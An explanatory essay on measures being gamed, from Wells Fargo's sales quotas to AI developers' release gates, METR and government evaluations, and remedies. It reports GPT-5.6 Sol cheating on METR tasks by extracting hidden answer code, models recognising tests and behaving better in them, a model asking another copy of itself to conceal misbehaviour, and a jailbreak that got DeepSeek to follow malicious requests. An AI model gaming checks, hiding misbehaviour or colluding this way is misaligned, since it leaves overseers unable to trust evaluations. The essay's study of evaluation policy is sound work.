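The American bank Wells Fargo shows what can happen when pay and jobs depend on a count. It wanted every household to hold eight of its products, such as current accounts and credit cards, on the theory that customers with many products were loyal and profitable. Branch staff earned bonuses for meeting sales quotas and could lose their jobs for missing them. Some opened accounts without customers' knowledge, forged signatures or moved customers' money into new accounts to make them look active.

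The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years, and in September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. It then abolished its product sales goals for branch staff. In 2017 it estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts opened since 2009 might have been unauthorised, about 2 per cent of the 165 million it had reviewed. In 2020 it paid a further $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

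That 2 per cent is probably a poor guide to how much the quotas distorted sales. The bank looked for suspicious patterns, such as accounts that nobody had used, so it could have counted some genuine accounts. But it would not have counted cards that customers reluctantly accepted but did not need.

Harris and Tayler (2019), in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, present the scandal as a case of surrogation. They argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships and that the number of products only measured them. This fits executives who may have believed the number showed how close those relationships were, but not the employee who forged a signature, since she knew the customer had not asked for the account. She was gaming the measure under threat, and clearer thinking about strategy would not have made her job safer.

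The token leaderboards were mild by comparison. They offered titles and status, nobody has shown that an employee at Meta or Amazon lost a job over a low total, and most of the waste fell on the employer, which paid for the tokens. But a company that tied dismissal to token use would have less protection against employees gaming the measure than Wells Fargo had, because customers eventually notice accounts they did not open, while nobody outside the company would complain about an agent summarising the same document all night.

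### OpenAI's scorecard

In July 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed a replacement for counting use. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) recommends that companies judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar", which depends on whether AI completes work that matters, what each successful task costs, how often people can rely on the result, and whether each dollar buys more work as use grows. A company starts with one kind of work and defines what "done" means. It then divides the full cost, including employees' time, human review, retries and corrections, by the number of tasks that met the required standard. It also records how many results were ready to use, how many needed correction and how many a person had to finish.

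This is much better than counting tokens, because waste now makes the score worse. But the result depends on how a company treats failures. In an invented example, a lawyer checks every draft of 100 contracts, and each bad draft costs $60 to redo.

| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| AI cost per contract | $0.50 | $5 |
| Checking per contract | $10 | $10 |
| Good drafts out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
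| Cost per good draft, if nobody redoes the bad ones | $15.00 | $16.67 |
| Cost per finished contract, if a lawyer redoes them | $28.50 | $21.00 |

The cheaper model is the better choice only if the firm can leave failed tasks undone. If somebody has to finish them, the more expensive model is better. OpenAI includes corrections, which suggests counting the cost of finishing failed tasks, and that is the right calculation for contracts that a client is waiting for.

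OpenAI benefits from that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* points out that the company's models are among the most expensive, and that many customers already look at results but respond by sending everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them. Friar's article also promotes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Customers therefore have reason to run the comparison on their own work rather than rely on the benchmark results in Friar's article. OpenAI's interest doesn't make the formula wrong, since customers can apply it to any supplier's model and may find that the cheap one is better value.

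The formula has a weakness unrelated to OpenAI's interests. It counts tasks that meet a standard as "useful" without measuring what they are worth. One of Friar's examples of "done" is a code change that passes its tests, although METR found that maintainers would reject about half of such changes. The team that wants a good score also often sets the standard and checks the work. If lawyers using the cheaper model spent half as long on each draft and therefore missed half of the bad ones, the firm would record 85 good drafts at a total cost of $550. The cost of each would appear to fall from $15 to about $6.50, although the contracts would be no better. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied were under similar pressure when they approved more code without comment. The law firm could guard against this by having a lawyer from another team recheck a random sample of accepted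 contracts and adding the cost of any mistakes to the total.

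## Safety thresholds at AI developers: evaluations as release gates

A developer that releases an AI model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon may be unable to correct the mistake later, so several companies have promised to test for dangerous abilities and to let the results limit what they do. A release gate is a rule that makes a decision to train or release a system depend on an evaluation result. Anthropic published a set of such rules in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted a similar set within months. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, partly because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold.

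### How a gate works

A developer names a dangerous capability, chooses tests that would reveal it, and commits to stronger safeguards or a pause if the results are bad. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical or biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the original Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, requires filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time.

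OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. The April 2025 version covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

A developer facing a release gate benefits from a low score, whereas the Meta employee on a token leaderboard wanted a high one. The developer can get a low score without cheating, because a model that fails a carelessly prepared test might pass with better instructions or more attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering, but it saw little risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's abilities.

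The developer also writes the rules and can change them. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied the standard for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, but outsiders find it hard to tell a sensible correction from a weaker standard, as they did when the Welsh government reduced its ambulance target.

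### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

According to Anthropic (2026), the old policy succeeded in pushing the company to build better filters against biological misuse, and other developers and some lawmakers copied the approach. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this mostly did not happen. The company gives three reasons for rewriting the policy.

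The first is a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nor did passing show that the risk was high, since making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The company concluded that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers".

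When it was unclear whether a model needed the safeguards, Anthropic introduced them anyway. This precaution works much better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose that filters cost 1 unit and would prevent harm worth 20 if the model really is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability of danger exceeds 5 per cent, and an ambiguous test result may well support a probability that high. A pause that costs 10 units and prevents the same harm needs a probability above 50 per cent. Ambiguous evidence can therefore justify ASL-3 safeguards but fall far short of justifying a pause, especially to a competitor who doubts the danger.

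Anthropic's other two reasons were an American political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that protecting models against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

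Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind, though it remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

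Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to find more ways around its biological filters than the outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic could have met it because its internal team improved or because outsiders reported fewer ways around the filters, so the result means little without knowing how many the outsiders found.

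Critics see commercial pressure behind the rewrite. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. They include the abandoned commitment to stop alone if necessary, alongside $500 billion in deals for computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the company's Mythos model.

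Both explanations depend on competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It would also lose customers, so either motive could lead to the same decision. Its policy concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A case in which the thresholds pointed towards caution and caution was expensive would be better evidence of the company's motives. One arose in November 2026.

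### Staff surveys and a threshold for AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner, so Anthropic has a threshold for it. Until February 2026, that threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's automated tests for this were close to saturation, as SWE-bench Verified was, and good scores no longer showed whether a model could replace a researcher or only assist one. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

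This evidence is weak because, even if the 16 had been a random sample, as many as 17 per cent of their colleagues could have disagreed with them. The 16 also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but described such assessments as "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

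Staff are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and others without it. They believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that is no reason to think that people now judge their effect more accurately.

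The threshold itself has changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, it is reached if the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' worth of progress at the usual rate happens in one year. For example, if the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year of doubled progress.

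In April, Anthropic's threshold compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed without such help. This added condition could make the threshold harder to reach but not easier. Anthropic was getting close to the threshold by then.

METR investigated this between August and October with unusual access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so the estimate doesn't show whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR also asked staff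 about their productivity. Those using the most capable internal model put it at about 12 times what it would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Employees may have exaggerated, but both the 1.9 and the 12 could be right, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived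 from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). According to the system card for its newest model, dated the day before the announcement, that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it failed to introduce the required safeguards in time. Under the new one, meeting the threshold leads mainly to outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and to a delay only in the two situations described above. Anthropic nevertheless slowed down on 30 November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted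 the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

A six-week delay matters in an industry whose leaders are often only a few months apart, so it is evidence against the view that commercial pressure decides everything at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that the gate works, because Amodei chose the length of the delay and nobody outside the company could have predicted from the policy that it would be six weeks rather than none or a year. Anthropic also admits in its flotation filing that it had not always noticed faster progress immediately and might miss it in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

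### Three estimates for one model

A test result can depend on how the evaluator treats cheating, as in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

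GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon with them left out and with them counted as successes (METR, 2026).

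A simplified example shows how these choices affect the result. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success on this task.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
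|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 in 10 | 7 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 in 6 | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 7 in 10 | 37 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's estimates are much further apart than those in the example. Locating the horizon on the curve requires tasks long enough for the model to fail often. If cheating counts as success, few failures remain and the estimate lies far beyond the longest task. If METR excludes the cheating, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

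How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An employer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Excluding attempts that involve cheating can overstate the model's ability, because the model may cheat mainly on tasks it cannot solve. For a release gate, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice, because it gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability. A model that breaks into a grading system has failed the programming task, but it has also demonstrated a skill that should worry a safety evaluator.

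METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on expert judgement and the developer's own data, much like Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

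METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR understood that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private data, so METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic had a similar right to redact METR's work in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make that work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others speed up too.

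### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. The company's engineers had written software that detected a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced emissions during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

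AI models can also tell, at least sometimes, that they are being tested. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned extensively about its test environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model may learn in training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If training rewards good conduct in situations that resemble tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

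A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem only if the model also behaves differently in them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 per cent of real situations, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will find about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20.

A clean result is therefore hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a better-behaved model from a more secretive one.

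### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways around developers' safeguards. They can consult government specialists in weapons and computer security, including some with classified knowledge, and they earn nothing from a model's release. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. It also said the UK institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

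This work depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company gave the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed. Without that access, a tester can examine only what any customer sees, and cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that users might bypass. Developers also influence how long the testers have before a launch. Both institutes have worked through voluntary agreements, and a developer that dislikes their findings can release the model anyway.

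Models that anyone can download are an exception. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own computers. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to publish these results, but it has interests of its own, since it belongs to a government that wants American AI to prevail.

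*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would change the institutes' position. Government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test advanced models, and regulators could block a commercial release, a training run or internal use. Independent evaluators would also work inside developers with access similar to employees'. Calvin had criticised an earlier draft bill from Anthropic for making it very hard for the government to block a system, so much would depend on the standard of proof. Ambiguous evaluation results would favour release if regulators had to demonstrate danger, but would prevent it if developers had to demonstrate safety.

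### Expiry dates, secrecy and other remedies

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that every measure becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it, so regulators should plan for this. It proposes that each evaluation lapse on a fixed date unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, scores that bunch together among the best systems, and gains that do not appear in real use.

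An expiry date might have retired SWE-bench Verified sooner. A release gate also needs a rule for the period after a test expires and before its replacement is ready. If releases are allowed during that period, the developer benefits from not replacing the test. Someone other than the developer should also decide whether a test remains valid. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, but it made every change itself, even though the policy was meant to restrain it.

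The essay also recommends using several measures and several evaluators with different incentives. If each of three tests misses a dangerous model one time in five, and they fail independently, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if the model recognises all three as tests, they may all miss the danger together. Additional evaluators help most when they use different methods. For example, one could set tasks for the model, another could read the company's internal logs and a third could interview its staff.

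Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses four defences against gaming that could apply to a release gate.

| Defence | At a release gate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The developer does not know the questions | Repeated use gives them away |
| Randomisation | Evaluators draw the tests by lot | Developers may consider it unfair, and some draws will miss important dangers |
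| Diversification | Evaluators use many kinds of evidence | It fails if one trick works against all of them |
| After-the-fact specification | Evaluators choose or weight the tests once the model is finished | The evaluators have more room for favouritism |

Suppose a government has ten secret tests and a developer has prepared for six of them. If the government always used those six, the developer would pass. If it draws two at random, the chance that the developer has prepared for both is 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three. Secrecy and random choice work well against a company that trains for particular questions, but less well against a model that detects something artificial about tests in general.

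Anthropic practises a form of after-the-fact specification. It says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Manheim recommends such flexibility because participants have less reason to game results when they do not know how evaluators will weigh them. But he wants someone not directly involved to make the choice. When a developer chooses the decisive evidence after seeing its own model's results, the technique no longer protects against gaming and gives the developer more freedom to reach the answer it prefers.

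Manheim also warns that a limit can become a target, as when airlines schedule crews for nearly the maximum legal hours. A developer could similarly treat any model below the threshold as safe enough, even though the tests are too imprecise to distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

The closest equivalent to West Virginia's road test is to compare a model's behaviour in evaluations with its behaviour in ordinary use. If it misbehaves in 0.2 per cent of tests and 2 per cent of real tasks of the same kind, the evaluator has evidence that the tests are unrepresentative, even without knowing how the model recognises them. Developers hold nearly all the data this requires, and the NIST report on monitoring found that methods for checking systems after release were still immature. The comparison comes too late to stop that model's release, but it could show how far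 to trust the same tests for the next one.
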